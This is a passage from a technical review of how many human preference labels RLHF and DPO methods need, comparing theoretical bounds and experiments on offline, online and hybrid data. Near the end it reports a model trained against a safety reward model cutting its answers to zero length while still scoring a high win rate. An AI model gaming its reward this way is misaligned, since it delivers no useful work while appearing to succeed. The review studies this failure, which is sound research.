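2. Choose two policies whose average features differ in a direction that earlier choices covered poorly. Repeat this until there are enough pairs of policies.
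3. Run each pair of policies once and send all the resulting trajectories to annotators.
4. Fit a reward model and compute its best policy.

For H steps, this takes on the order of κ²d²H⁵/ε² labels if features and reward weights have bounded length. With a single step, the bound is again κ²d²/ε², even though no label influences any later comparison, so annotators can work in parallel without waiting for training. The same trajectories can be used to learn several reward functions, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, but each needs its own labels.

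κ remains exponential in the largest total reward. Zhan and colleagues show that comparing single actions can reduce it, because it then depends on how much one action can matter.

Kim and colleagues designed a similar plan for language models with a KL penalty. For each prompt, they compute a G-optimal distribution over responses. Because labels reveal only differences between responses, they subtract the average features under that distribution from each response's features. A second design determines how often to use each prompt. The combined plan guarantees that the largest value is at most d², instead of d, and they leave open whether d is achievable.

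The learner then runs DPO twice. In each round, half of the pairs come from the fixed plan and half from the current policy. The planned pairs ensure that the policy after the first round covers the best policy well, and the second round makes the estimate accurate. If βR is about 1, each round needs on the order of dR²/ε² labels, which no longer depends on the starting model's coverage coefficient C.

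For ten features, R = 20 and ε = 0.1, this gives 800,000 labels over both rounds, while on-policy DPO could need 485 million in its first batch. The exploring algorithm of Xiong and colleagues also avoids dependence on C, but it needed 36 batches with ten features and must compute a new exploration policy after each one. One planned batch and one update can therefore replace most of this batch-by-batch adaptation.

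The plan is much less practical for a full language model. The theorem requires ε to be below about 1/d, so with 4,096 features and R = 20, each round needs about 27 trillion labels, ignoring constants. The learner must also solve a separate design problem for every prompt, over all possible responses. A developer could restrict the design to a list of generated candidates, but it would then miss any good response not on the list.

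Some savings do require adaptation. A plan made in advance can't focus labels on close pairs, because nobody knows yet which pairs are close. It also can't keep replacing the comparison response with a better one, as SE-POPO does to avoid the exponential dependence on the reward range.

### Comparing the best of several responses

A simpler way to choose which responses to compare needs no features. The developer samples N responses to a prompt, finds the best one, and pairs it with either the worst or another chosen at random. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a reward model learns from such pairs if the selection is always correct.

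They first studied a version in which the rejected response is a separate random sample. Let F(y) be the share of sampled responses that are no better than y. If every individual response is rare, the learned reward is approximately

(N − 1) · log F(y) + a constant

This reward ranks responses correctly, but its size depends on N and the source of the responses, not on how much better people find one response than another. A response at the 90th percentile gets 0.59 more reward than the median response when N is 2, and 4.1 more when N is 8. Raising N without raising β therefore weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. With β = 1 and the reference model as the source, the optimal policy has the same distribution as the best of N samples from the reference model.

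In practice, the rejected response comes from the same N samples, so the better response always wins and the estimated differences could grow without limit. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if the reward class is convex and limits the size of rewards, the result approaches that of the simpler version as N grows.

A larger N widens the margins between responses, which makes each pair more informative. But it reduces connectivity, which is how well the comparisons link responses across the whole range of quality. If each pair consists of the best of the N samples and a random one of the others, both responses are below the median only when all N samples are. This happens in 25% of pairs for N = 2 and in 0.4% for N = 8, so with a larger N the reward model is trained on few comparisons between mediocre responses.

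Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the bottleneck. They also recommend changing the source so that more responses fall between those the reward model must distinguish. With N = 8, responses at the 98th and 99th percentiles differ in learned reward by 0.07. If a different source moved the worse response to the median and left the better one at the 99th percentile, the difference would be 4.8.

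The advice about scarce labels counts each selected pair as one label, but a person who picks the best of eight responses has to read all eight and, if comparing them in pairs, make at least seven comparisons. Selecting pairs this way saves human work only if an automated judge does it, and the reward model then also learns that judge's mistakes.

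## How much does an existing dataset reduce the need for new labels?

Many developers have preference data from an earlier model or a public dataset before they request any new labels. In the two-answer example, a dataset of 50,000 pairs from the reference model contains about 100 comparisons of A with B. Identifying the better answer takes about 150, so a learner that can request comparisons of A with B directly needs only about 50 new labels. If the old dataset never included B, the learner would still need all 150.

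### Covered and uncovered directions

When rewards are linear in d features, the same reasoning applies to each direction in feature space. If the old data provide information ν about a direction and new labels add m, the variance of the estimated reward weight in that direction is about 1/(ν + m), so new labels help most in directions where ν is small.

*Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Tkachuk et al., 2026) calculates the saving when old data cover all but k of the d directions. The calculation assumes that the learner observes a noisy numerical reward for each response, not a comparison, and can try any feature vector of length at most 1. A direction counts as uncovered if the old data provide at most one observation's worth of information about it, and as covered if they provide at least (d − k)T/k observations' worth, where T is the number of new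 observations.

The largest error in any estimated reward is about

√( Σ 1/(information about each direction) )

If the learner divides its T new observations evenly among the k uncovered directions, each direction gets T/k observations, and together these directions contribute k²/T to the sum. The covered directions contribute at most k/T. The error is therefore about k/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes about k²/ε² new observations, compared with d²/ε² without the existing dataset.

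With d = 100 features, k = 10 of them not covered by the existing dataset, and ε = 0.1, the k²/ε² bound gives 10,000 new observations instead of a million. Earlier analyses guaranteed only dk/ε², or 100,000, because they used an error radius of √d even when most directions were already nearly determined. Chandak and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on k²/ε² in general by more than a constant factor.

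These savings require a lot of old data. The definition of a covered direction requires at least 8.1 million old observations in this example. If only the final error matters, a short calculation suggests that about 810,000 would be enough, because the covered directions would then add about as much error as the uncovered ones. Even then, saving 990,000 new observations takes about 810,000 old ones. If the old data cover every direction evenly, each old observation replaces one new one, because the total number of observations, old and new, must be about d²/ε².

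The calculation also assumes that old and new rewards are the same. Suppose earlier annotators preferred B to A 45% of the time, while current users prefer it 60% of the time. A learner that pools 1,000 old comparisons with the new ones needs about 500 new labels before B wins even half of the combined comparisons. Starting from scratch, it would need 150 labels to identify B as better. According to *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026), Cheung and Lyu proved tight upper and lower bounds for combining offline and online data whose rewards differ in this way.

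### Adding old comparisons to an exploring learner

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines old preference labels with XPO. Its method, HPO, collects new labels, unlike the similarly named HyPO, which adds only unlabelled responses. HPO follows XPO's procedure and takes the second response of each new pair from a comparison policy, such as a mixture of past policies. In each round t, it also draws γ pairs at random, with replacement, from the old dataset and adds them to the DPO loss on all the new labels. For the optimism term, it samples t + γ responses from the comparison policy. With γ = 0, HPO is the same as XPO.

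Bose and colleagues make the same assumptions as XPO, including its limit of V_max/β on log-ratios, and they also assume that the old labels follow the same reward as the new ones. They impose no coverage condition on the old dataset. They say the earlier hybrid analysis by Xiong and co-authors needed the data to cover the best policy.

Their general theorem bounds the shortfall by order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( (1 + γ/T) · S · log(|Π|T/δ) · log T / T )

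S measures how often a policy can be badly wrong about the next pair while being nearly right about earlier ones. Old data reduce S because a policy then counts only if it is also nearly right about the old pairs.

For linear rewards, Bose and colleagues set γ in proportion to T and derive a shortfall of order

R_max · e^(2R_max) · √(d · k / T)

where k is again the number of poorly covered directions. They compare this with lower bounds of order √(d²/n) for purely offline and purely online learning from n labels. The hybrid bound is smaller than both when k is well below d.

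Bose and colleagues derive their lower bounds from known ones for numerical rewards, using much the same argument that Sekhari and colleagues used for bandits. The argument uses the fact that if independent Gumbel noise is added to the rewards of two responses, each response gets the larger noisy reward with exactly its Bradley-Terry probability. Bose and colleagues call their result optimal, with matching lower bounds, but these bounds cover only the offline and online cases, and their proof leaves out the KL penalty.

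More seriously, the linear upper bound doesn't depend on the size of the old dataset. Suppose the dataset has just d labels, one for each feature. When T is much larger than d, every direction counts as covered, so k is zero and the bound vanishes. But an online learner could collect those d labels first and then run HPO, which would put it below the lower bound that Bose and colleagues proved for every online learner. The upper bound therefore can't be right as stated.

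One gap in the proof is that its last step drops the covered directions from a sum that limits S, even though their contributions don't vanish. With γ = T, a direction with average information λ contributes log(1 + 4/λ). The average λ across d directions is at most 4/d, so the contributions average at least log(1 + d), or 4.6 for 100 features. Drawing the same few labels many times also adds no information.

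Even if a corrected proof restored the bound, it would be too loose to show most savings. With R_max = 1, the number of labels in the bound includes a factor of e⁴, about 55, that the online lower bound lacks, so the theorem would prove a saving only if the existing dataset left fewer than 1 in 55 directions uncovered.

A simulation with 100 features and 500 possible responses gives better support for the method itself. The old dataset contained 500 pairs from the reference model. Offline methods did poorly on this dataset, but HPO used it to reach a smaller shortfall than online methods with the same total number of labels, old and new.

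HPO has no protection against a biased dataset. Because γ grows in proportion to T, the old labels keep their influence however many new ones arrive. If the old and new comparisons of A with B have equal total weight, and B wins 35% of the old ones and 60% of the new ones, B's pooled win rate is 47.5% and the learner still favours A.

### Labels from a rater of uncertain competence

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, model the old rater's mistakes explicitly. The rater has two parameters:

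- Deliberateness, b, multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. At b = 0 the rater chooses at random, and a very large b means that the rater always picks the response they think is better.
- Knowledgeability, λ, measures how close the rater's reward weights are to the true ones. Each weight has a random error with standard deviation 1/λ.

The warmPref-PS algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the true reward weights and first updates it with the old comparisons. In each round, it draws weights from this distribution, gives the best response under those weights, observes a numerical score rather than a preference label, and updates the distribution again. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents a successor, PSPL, which learns from comparisons of trajectories.

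With K possible responses, the regret of warmPref-PS over T rounds is of order

√( T · m · (log m + p · log(K/p)) ) + T · p · √(log K)

Here m is an upper bound on the expected number of responses that could still be best given the old data, and p is an upper bound on the chance that the old data wrongly exclude the best one. A large dataset from an excellent rater brings m close to 1 and p close to zero, so regret barely grows. With a poor rater, m can be as large as K, and the old data do little to reduce the need for new labels.

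Agnihotri and colleagues also give a formula for how many old comparisons are enough to identify the better of two responses. If the rater is perfectly knowledgeable and there is no initial opinion, the number is log(1/ε − 1)/(bΔ), where Δ is the reward difference. This formula underestimates the number needed. In the two-answer example with b = 1 and ε = 0.05, it gives eight comparisons, but the majority of eight labels, with ties broken at random, would be wrong 29% of the time.

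Modelling a rater's bias limits the damage it can do. Because the algorithm takes λ into account, even unlimited data from one rater leave each reward weight uncertain by about 1/λ, and new scores can correct the remaining error. The theorem assumes that the algorithm has the correct values of both parameters. In simulations with ten responses and 20 old comparisons, wrong values raised regret, but warmPref-PS still did better than methods that ignored the old data. But if λ is set far too high, the algorithm will at first give a biased rater's comparisons almost full weight.

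### Demonstrations from an expert

An existing dataset may contain good behaviour instead of comparisons. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from n demonstrations by an expert whose policy they assume is optimal. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, works in two stages:

1. Fit a policy that imitates the expert and a model of how actions change the state. Keep only policies whose trajectories have a distribution close to that of the imitation. The allowed distance shrinks like 1/√n.
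2. Collect preference labels on trajectories from the remaining policies, choosing pairs whose comparison is most uncertain.

Regret over T comparisons is, up to logarithms and factors for the size of the task, at most of order

√T · √(log(1 + T/n)) + √T / √(n · γ_min)

where γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert reaches any state and action at a given step. With T = 10,000 and γ_min = 0.01, this is about 93 for 10,000 demonstrations and 11 for a million. For fixed T, it falls towards zero as n grows.

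The demonstrations can cause this fall without making each label more useful. The proof shows that any two remaining policies differ in average features by at most order 1/√n, so a learner that picked one of them without any labels would have regret of order T/√n. When n is much larger than T, the first term of the bound is also about T/√n, so the demonstrations account for nearly all of the reduction. When T is much larger than n, the bound returns to order √T, and the demonstrations improve only a logarithmic factor.

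The second term is also a problem for language models, where each state is the entire text so far. If an expert chooses between two equally good tokens at each of 100 steps, γ_min is 2^−100, and it would take about 10^30 demonstrations to bring this term down to √T.

Demonstrations from a biased expert can give a worse result than having no demonstrations. If the expert always answers A in the two-answer example, enough demonstrations will eliminate every policy that favours B, and the preference labels can't restore them. Random mistakes seem less dangerous. In a small grid task, 1,000 clean demonstrations left 8% of candidate policies. When Macuglia and colleagues replaced 10% of the expert's actions with random ones, 66% remained, and at 20% noise, 95% remained. The noisy demonstrations did little to reduce exploration, but they also ruled out few policies.

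### Reward models that are partly wrong

A developer may also have reward models trained for another language or task. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such models only to decide which responses to show to people. Its algorithm, TPO, computes the best policy for each of W old reward models. In a fraction α of rounds, it uses XPO for ordinary exploration. In the others, it draws one response from the available policy with the highest estimated value and one from the reference model.

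One of the available policies comes from a pessimistic fit to all the labels collected so far. This policy keeps improving, so the learner can eventually do better than every old reward model.

A high value is a useful criterion because of the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, a policy's coverage coefficient for the best policy is at most about

1 + e^(2R_max/β) · (the policy's shortfall)/β

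Without a penalty, two policies can have almost equal rewards but never give the same response, so neither covers the other.

Let s be the shortfall of the best old model's policy. If s is above zero and α is small enough, regret after T rounds is of order W√T until about W²/s² rounds, and eventually of order √T, ignoring factors exponential in R_max. With three old models (W = 3) and s = 0.05, the early stage lasts about 3,600 rounds. XPO's regret contains √C_cov instead of W. If C_cov is 1,000, √C_cov is about 32, so the old models could reduce early regret by a factor of about ten.

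The later guarantee, which depends on neither W nor C_cov, may apply only after many more labels. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the coverage formula guarantees a coefficient of 2 only when the shortfall is below 2 × 10^−10. At a rate of 1/√T, reaching that shortfall takes more than 10^19 labels.

Only human labels enter the fit, so a biased reward model doesn't distort the final reward estimate, but it can waste labels on poor responses. Testing a model whose policy has shortfall s_w adds regret of at most order e^(4R_max)/s_w. If all the old models are poor, the bound allows regret up to 1/α times as large as without them, where α is the fraction of rounds that use ordinary exploration. This factor is 2 when α is one half. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1 again, it is about 22,000 when α = e^(−R_max/β), the value Huang and colleagues use in their main result.

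### Offline, online and hybrid rates

The table below compares how many labels or observations the three regimes need for a final error of ε, up to constant and logarithmic factors. It assumes rewards linear in d known features and no KL penalty. The offline row assumes that the dataset covers all directions evenly (Λ² = d). The hybrid row counts only new labels and assumes that the old data leave k directions uncovered and determine the others accurately.

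| Collection | Comparisons: proved to be enough | Comparisons: lower bound | Numerical rewards: upper and lower bounds agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | κ²d²/ε² | d²/ε² | d²/ε² |
| Online | κ²d²/ε² | d²/ε² | d²/ε² |
| Hybrid | κ²d²/ε², by ignoring the old data | **No published bound** | k²/ε² |

HPO's claimed hybrid rate, R_max² · e^(4R_max) · dk/ε², is omitted because its proof has a gap. The online lower bound implies a hybrid lower bound of k²/ε². If the best response depends only on the k features that the old data don't cover, those data don't help, and the learner faces an online problem with k features. The true hybrid rate for comparisons therefore lies between k²/ε² and κ²d²/ε².

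The table also leaves out the 1/ε rates that Wu and colleagues, among others, proved, because those rates depend on a KL penalty. HPO and TPO also include this penalty in their objectives, but their bounds still correspond to 1/ε². Kim and co-authors' offline lower bound is left out because it concerns parameter error.

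## Do the predicted savings appear in trained models?

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a tenfold saving in labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026). They trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters on comparisons of its own responses. Their best algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match an offline method that used 200,000. They say earlier work had reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five.

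The labels come from a simulated rater, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It draws each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so the Bradley-Terry assumption holds exactly, which it would not for human annotators. The same rater compares the trained policy with the original model on 1,000 new prompts.

### How the algorithm works

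Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, each of which gets one label per prompt:

| Algorithm | Which pair gets a label | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two responses from the starting model | After all labels |
| Periodic | Two responses from the latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retrained from scratch |
| Online | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy | Every 64 labels |
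| Information-directed | The most uncertain pair among 16 responses from the current policy | Every 64 labels |

To estimate uncertainty, the information-directed algorithm adds 100 small networks to the reward model. Each is the sum of a fixed random part and a trained part. Training brings the networks' outputs close together where labels are plentiful, but their random differences remain elsewhere. The algorithm picks the pair of responses whose predicted win probability varies most across the networks.

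This rule also avoids lopsided comparisons. If the networks' estimates of a reward difference range from 4 to 6, the win probability varies only between 98.2% and 99.8%, whereas estimates from −1 to 1 give probabilities between 27% and 73%. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the rule chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral." The least uncertain pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which is much like comparing A with A in the two-answer example.

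The policy then learns from the reward model. Each update changes the log-probability of a response in proportion to

P(it beats the other response) − 1/2 + a small positive constant

Asghari and colleagues call the constant an affirmative nudge. Without it, the signals for the two responses in a pair cancel, for example +0.10 and −0.10. A constant of 0.01 changes them to +0.11 and −0.09, so training slightly favours the responses that the policy already gives. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge.

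### Fresh sampling or uncertainty?

Periodic and online collection both did much better than offline collection, and choosing uncertain pairs brought another large gain. Asghari and colleagues plot these results as curves but quantify the saving only for the full algorithm, so they don't report exactly how much each change contributed to the tenfold gain.

The online and information-directed algorithms differ mainly in which pair of responses they send for labelling, so comparing them isolates the effect of using uncertainty to choose pairs fairly well. The information-directed algorithm also has a larger output network, but Asghari and colleagues found that enlarging this network did not help the other algorithms.

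The effect of fresh sampling is harder to isolate because the online algorithm also has the nudge, which the offline one lacks. The online algorithm also trains the policy on eight ordered pairs per label, compared with two offline, and selects many of them for their high and low estimated rewards, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. The reward model matters too. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from labels, without a reward model, they got only some improvement over offline training.

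In the two-answer example, choosing which pair to label from 16 responses can save labels. A random pair compares A with B for about one prompt in 500, but a set of 16 responses includes B for about one prompt in 63. An algorithm that always compares A with B when it can needs about 9,500 labels instead of 75,000 to get 150 useful ones, even if the policy never changes.

This algorithm combines active querying with on-policy collection, but does nothing to make the policy produce rare responses more often. It samples only from the five most probable tokens at each step, so it can never generate a response that requires any other token. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case XPO is meant for, where a valuable response is too rare to appear by chance.

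### Why one label budget cannot confirm a rate

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would match a billion offline labels with only a million, a thousandfold saving. They did not train at either scale. They fitted each method's win rate after n labels with

1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

and extended the curves. The offline curve has to reach 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the main comparison.

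A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that b is about twice as large for the information-directed algorithm as for the offline one, so the saving would keep growing without limit. In Kim and colleagues' theorem for on-policy DPO, the saving grows at first but levels off once coverage is good.

The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. But if the original model already gives the best possible answer to 10% of prompts, no policy can win more than half of those comparisons, so the highest possible win rate is 95%. The assumed maximum strongly affects the result. Suppose a method wins 70% of comparisons after 2,000 labels and 80% after 20,000. If the maximum is 100%, b is 0.18 and the method reaches 90% after about a million labels. If the maximum is 85%, b is 0.48 and the method never reaches 90%.

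Results at a single label budget provide even less information about how quickly the shortfall shrinks as labels are added. Suppose a policy falls short of the best one by ε = 0.1 after 10,000 labels. This result fits both a requirement of 100/ε² labels and one of 1,000/ε. With a million labels, the first formula gives a shortfall of 0.01 and the second gives 0.001.

A win rate also doesn't measure ε. In most of the theorems, ε is the shortfall from the best possible J, which nobody knows for a real language model. Asghari and colleagues optimise a different objective, because they penalise divergence from a moving average of the policy's earlier versions instead of from a fixed reference model.

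Their main comparison avoids these problems because it looks at how many labels each method needs to reach the same win rate. It is good evidence of a tenfold saving in labels at one level of performance, with this model and rater.

### More rounds, but also more labels

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model as the source of labels and β = 0.05. The off-policy version reused the first batch of labels, while the on-policy version labelled new responses in every round. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, adjusted for the length of the answers:

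| Training | Batches of labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% |
| Off-policy, three passes | 1 | 41.3% |
| On-policy, round 1 | 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy, round 2 | 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy, round 3 | 3 | 45.4% |

On-policy training finished four points ahead, but it used three times as many labels. When each version had one batch of labels, the off-policy version was ahead because it made more passes over the data. A fairer baseline would train off-policy on the same total number of labels, with the extra labels collected on more pairs from the starting model.

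The same problem affects their experiment on summarising posts, where a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Over five runs, off-policy DPO started getting worse after its first pass, while on-policy DPO kept improving with up to five times as many labels.

The central prediction of Kim and colleagues' theorem is that coverage improves from round to round, but they did not measure coverage in either experiment. The gains on AlpacaEval shrank from 7.9 to 3.3 to 2.3 points, as they would if the policy were converging quickly, but most learning curves flatten this way.

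### Explanations that failed

Tang, Guo and colleagues tested coverage more directly in an earlier study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They gave offline and online learners the same labels, from a simulated rater with 11 billion parameters. The offline learner trained its policy directly on the labels, while the online learner used them to train a preference model, which then judged new responses from the policy. Song and colleagues use "online" in the same sense, and as with their method HyPO, any gain comes without new labels.

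The policies had 770 million parameters in most experiments. On all four datasets, the online learner reached a higher peak win rate, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on all the data from an online run, in random order | Little improvement on three of the four datasets |
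| Offline responses are too poor | Train offline on responses from the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse at judging pairs | Compare judging accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
| The loss compares two responses | Train only on the winning response | Gap remains, except on one dataset |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrows slowly |

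The first test is the most relevant to the theorems. Tang and colleagues trained offline on the data from an online run. Training reproduced the online run when they kept the data in their original order, but most of the advantage disappeared when they shuffled them. The theorems on DPO assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss, which doesn't depend on the order of the data. So at least part of the online advantage came from the order in which gradient descent processed the data, which the theorems leave out.

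Coverage may matter more in larger models. On two of the three datasets that Tang and colleagues compared, training on shuffled online data came closer to the online result as the policies grew. The shuffled data also matched the online result when they trained only on winning responses.

In the second test, offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, so a good dataset needs more than good responses. This fits Song and colleagues' result that DPO needs global coverage, because comparisons between two excellent responses provide little information about the responses the policy gives at the start of training.

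### Do bonuses beat passive sampling?

XPO's designers tested it in 2024 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds, with labels from a preference model. XPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the same training without the exploration bonus. The designers cautioned that win rates could vary by three to four points between runs, so this two-point gain is weak evidence that the bonus helps.

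Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in their tests of DEPO, again with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as the source of labels. They also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write programs, where a pair's label depended on which program passed more tests. Scores after three rounds were:

| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Medium coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
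| DPO, no bonus | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 14.5 |
| XPO | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 15.2 |
| POPO | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 15.0 |
| DEPO | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 18.8 |

All three bonuses beat DPO on every measure in the table, and XPO's lead on AlpacaEval is about the same as in 2024. This is fair evidence that bonuses help a little, but the saving in labels is probably small. On the held-out prompts, DPO gained 5.9 points in its last round. At that pace, it would need about another quarter of a round to catch up with DEPO, so DEPO saves less than a tenth of the labels. The saving would be larger if DPO's progress slowed.

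These experiments don't test the exponential saving that XPO's theory predicts, because good responses to ordinary chat prompts are common. The coding problems are closer to a test, since the starting model solved only 3.8% of the medium ones, but plain DPO raised this to 14.5% without an exploration bonus. A proper test would vary how rare good responses are and count the labels needed to find one. The two XPO experiments also drew both responses in each pair from the current policy, whereas the version in XPO's main theorem draws one from the reference model.

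Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure coverage directly, but two of their figures contradict each other. They report that ten directions in feature space account for 69% of the variation in DPO's comparisons, and that the effective number of directions is 73% of the total. By their formula, if the first figure is right, the effective number is at most 21, or 4% of the 512 features they used. They compare coverage only between methods, not between rounds.

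### Does active choice beat random choice?

The information-directed algorithm succeeded, but a month later *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported a negative result from comparing active and random choice of pairs in on-policy DPO with equal label budgets. The experiments used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, several AI judges and, in most settings, three random seeds.

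On harmlessness prompts with labels from Skywork, a strong reward model, Llama-3.2-3B won 77% of comparisons with random choice and 73% with active choice. On two smaller models, the methods were within one point of each other. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, random choice did better on all three models, with the largest gap on Qwen3-1.7B (85% to 66%). Active choice also made each training cycle take 20 times as long.

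However, the active method was very different from the one the theorems recommend. It first selected the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then chose the pairs with the largest reward difference implied by the policy. It therefore favoured the lopsided comparisons that Asghari and colleagues' rule avoids. The two studies also differ in their models, judges and training methods, but the selection rule alone could explain much of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method.

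Their results also show why win rates need a second check. When they trained Gemma-2B with labels from Beaver, a reward model for safety, its average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, yet its win rate according to Beaver was above 70%. Accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed with active choice, but fell by 9.6 points on average with random choice, with very large differences between seeds.

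Outside language models, a better selection rule made a large difference. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated control tasks with a fixed dataset of unlabelled trajectories and only ten preference labels. Its method trains several reward models, each with a value function that estimates how much future reward a trajectory leads to. It then chooses the two trajectories whose difference in value the functions disagree about most. The goal is to use labels only to learn about rewards that affect which policy is best.

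In an ablation on seven robot-arm tasks, Yang and colleagues changed how they chose the ten comparisons and kept the rest of the training method the same:

| Choice of comparisons | Average score | Inserting a peg | Sweeping | Reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.1 | 13.8 | 28.7 | 83.3 |
| Reward models disagree most | 56.8 | 9.7 | 18.2 | 86.6 |
| OPRIDE | 83.5 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 88.0 |

On average, choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models was no better than choosing them at random, while OPRIDE's rule scored 25 points higher. About two-thirds of that gain came from the peg and sweeping tasks. On easier tasks such as reaching, random choice was nearly as good as OPRIDE's rule.

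Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for a related algorithm, in which the error due to having only K labels shrinks as 1/√K. With K = 10 the bound is too loose to be informative, so the theory does not explain why ten labels were enough.
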